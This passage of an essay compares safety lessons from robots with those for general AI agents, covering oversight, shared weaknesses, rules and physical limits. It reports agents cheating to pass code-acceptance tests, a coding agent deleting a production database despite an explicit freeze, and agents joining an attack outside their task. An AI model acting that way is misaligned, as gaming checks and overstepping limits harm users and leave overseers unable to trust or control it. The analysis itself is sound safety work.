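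| A company's target can cause harm although the machine works as intended | Carries over |
| Safeguards that share a weakness can fail together | Carries over |
| A machine should stop when it is unsure | Carries over in changed form |
| A new rule can fix each failure | Carries over in changed form |
| Nobody can list everything a machine should protect | Carries over in changed form |
| Engineers can find the objective in the code | Does not carry over |
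| Slow movement and a small body limit the harm | Does not carry over |
| A machine passes its test only by doing the job | Does not carry over |

The lesson about oversight is more useful than the sceptic suggests, because the robot cases show that oversight tends to lack either knowledge of the problem or the control to fix it. Ackerman knew what was wrong but had no control over the robot, while Coco's operator had control but couldn't see the glass. A company that asks only whether a human is "in the loop" would answer yes in Coco's case. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about approval steps for agents, which may be missing for the one operation that matters or become a formality.

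The sentence about accepted code in Vaid's experiments works like a company target on a smaller scale. Whoever writes such a sentence defines success, as Amazon's leaders did with pick rates, and can increase cheating without changing the model.

The evidence on shared weaknesses is thinner. In Vaid's study, an AI reviewer caught nearly all the cheats of worker agents built on the same model. Agents can still share a blind spot, as three light-based sensors can all miss the same pane of glass, but using the same model for both roles does not by itself prove that they do.

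Lessons about rules need the most adjustment for general agents. Coco's robots did not look for loopholes when the company told its operators never to drive through a bus shelter, but an agent may treat a rule in its instructions as one request among several. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database despite his explicit freeze on changes. Ocado's controller keeps its rule against collisions outside the route score, so that no saving in time can outweigh it. The equivalent for an agent is a limit it cannot cross, such as an account without permission to delete.

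Almost none of the physical limits on the harm a robot can do apply to a software agent. A sidewalk robot can block only one ramp at a time. The coding agent sold by the company Lovable wrote a security check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went online with the flaw, and one of them exposed the records of 18,697 users. If an agent is put inside a robot, the motors and battery limit its physical actions, but it may also have an internet connection.

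General AI agents have an advantage when an objective leaves something out. An early Roomba had no way to know that dog waste matters, and inverse reward design has to infer such things from the reward an engineer wrote. A language model is trained on text about carpets, dogs and hedgehogs, and can often work out what its user would mind without a list. But it may not act on that knowledge. METR found agents that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.
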